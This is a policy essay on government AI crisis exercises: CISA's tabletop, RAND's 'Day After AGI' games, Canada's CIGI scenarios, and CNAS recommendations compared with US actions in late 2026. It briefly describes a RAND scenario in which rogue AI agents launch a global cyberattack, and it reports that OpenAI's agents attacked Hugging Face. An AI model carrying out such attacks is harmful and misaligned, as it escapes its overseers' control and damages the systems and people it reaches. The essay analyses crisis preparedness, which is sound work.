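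CISA ran the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, practicing how to share information and coordinate their response to a cyber incident involving an AI system. The FBI, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense and Justice departments took part, as did OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and about ten other named companies.

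CISA's list of participants does not name the NSC staff, Anthropic or Google, though it includes unnamed "other leading technology firms". The exercise therefore mainly tested the operational level, well below the deputies. If the players had needed a decision from a cabinet secretary, they could only have guessed how long it would take.

The companies quoted in CISA's announcement are all complimentary, and none mentions anything that went wrong. But CISA did use the exercise to prepare a guide to working together on AI security incidents. It tested a draft in a second exercise, this time including operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their systems, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Testing a draft on the people who will have to use it is probably the most valuable thing such an exercise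 can do.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the Principals Committee and recommend to the President how to respond. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. RAND designs each scenario to be both an acute crisis and a sign of where AI is heading. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion.

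Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play summed across all players. Each run takes two hours, so the average group had 13 or 14 players, roughly the size of a real cabinet-level meeting. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders.

The scenario closest to the events of 2026 is Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the game. Players had to work out what the attack meant for national security, compare courses of action and agree on a recommendation. The report came out nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The real attack was far smaller, but anyone who had played the game would have known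 to ask whether a person was behind it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses another scenario to identify abilities the government might need. It proposes monitoring how advanced AI spreads, better systems for detecting disease outbreaks early, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. It also outlines playbooks for using these abilities. The list is sensible, but specialists might have written much the same one without playing a game.

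Canada held a comparable exercise in the spring of 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports the Prime Minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately.

### What a tabletop can prove

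A single exercise can prove that a gap exists, such as when nobody in the room knows who can order a data center to disconnect. But an exercise that goes smoothly is weak evidence that a real response would. The players know that something is about to happen, have cleared their schedules and can go home afterward. The designers also decide which facts are available, whereas in a real emergency the most important one may be missing.

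There were also too few runs to support strong conclusions. If half of all groups would make a certain serious mistake, four groups in a row would still avoid it one time in 16, since (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. So even if every group in the Robot Insurgency runs had handled some part of the crisis well, that would be modest evidence that real principals would do the same. Girven says the aim is to prepare rather than predict, which is the right way to read the results.

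RAND could test whether preparation helps by giving half of its groups a written plan before the game. Outside experts would then rate every group's recommendations without knowing which groups had the plan. If RAND ran one scenario 52 times, it would have 26 groups with the plan and 26 without, enough to detect a large effect.

Past exercises suggest that finding a problem is easier than fixing it. The Pentagon's Eligible Receiver exercise revealed confusion that the Solar Sunrise intrusions exposed again the next year. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a pandemic that started in China. Its draft report described confusion among agencies over who was leading the response and the country's inability to make enough protective equipment. Both problems occurred when Covid-19 reached the United States months later. In neither case had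 officials acted on the exercise's results in time.

### Plans written in advance

One of the fullest proposals for preparing the government is *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. It recommends a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the NSC. It also recommends contingency plans for particular AI dangers, so that officials can act faster when one appears. The table compares some of the recommendations with the situation in early December 2026.

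| CNAS's recommendation | What has happened |
|---|---|
| A working group led by the science office and the NSC | Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs |
| Make Commerce's testing center the lead agency on AI risks, and fund it properly | The center has $10 million a year, and White House officials have taken a growing part in directing it |
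| Prepare to require information from developers if voluntary sharing falls short | The White House told companies in October that they must disclose incidents, without naming a penalty |
| Write contingency plans for AI dangers | The administration has published none, but may have secret ones |
| Set up a way to learn from incidents | PPD-41 requires a review after some cyber incidents, but the administration dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members |

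Trump's officials have therefore acted on some of the same problems, usually in different ways. The difference in leadership could matter in an emergency. The CNAS group would have had an NSC official as joint leader, and so direct access to the people who can convene the deputies. The task force lacks that access. But the Director of National Intelligence has more influence than the leader of a working group, and two joint leaders might each leave a difficult decision to the other.

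CNAS sees the speed of AI progress as a reason to plan, while the administration's main objection to planning is that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. In 2022, forecasters and other experts put the chance that an AI system would win gold at the 2025 International Math Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 percent. A Google system reached that standard in July 2025. If experts misjudge timing this badly, officials can't safely wait until a danger looks close before they plan for it. A contingency plan for a stolen model also doesn't restrict any company until someone steals a model.

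CNAS also says that the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and that a badly handled AI disaster could provoke a similar reaction against the AI industry. However, electricity companies had begun canceling reactors because of their cost before either accident. Contradictory official statements did add to the fear after Three Mile Island.

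The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, focuses on what happens after a warning. It argues that laws on reporting AI incidents are not enough, because "reporting is not response", and that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It works with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies to test how existing laws would work in an AI crisis. It also promotes ways to check where powerful AI chips are and what is running on them.

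The claim that there is no federal plan is hard to check while the administration keeps its framework for evaluating models secret, and it is less true of AI-enabled cyberattacks, which PPD-41 covers. But the June export order against Anthropic supports the general complaint. Officials could have written a one-page plan, months before they needed it, that set out who would decide when to end such an order. They could use the five-part test to decide when to meet, and a plan like this as a starting point for the meeting.
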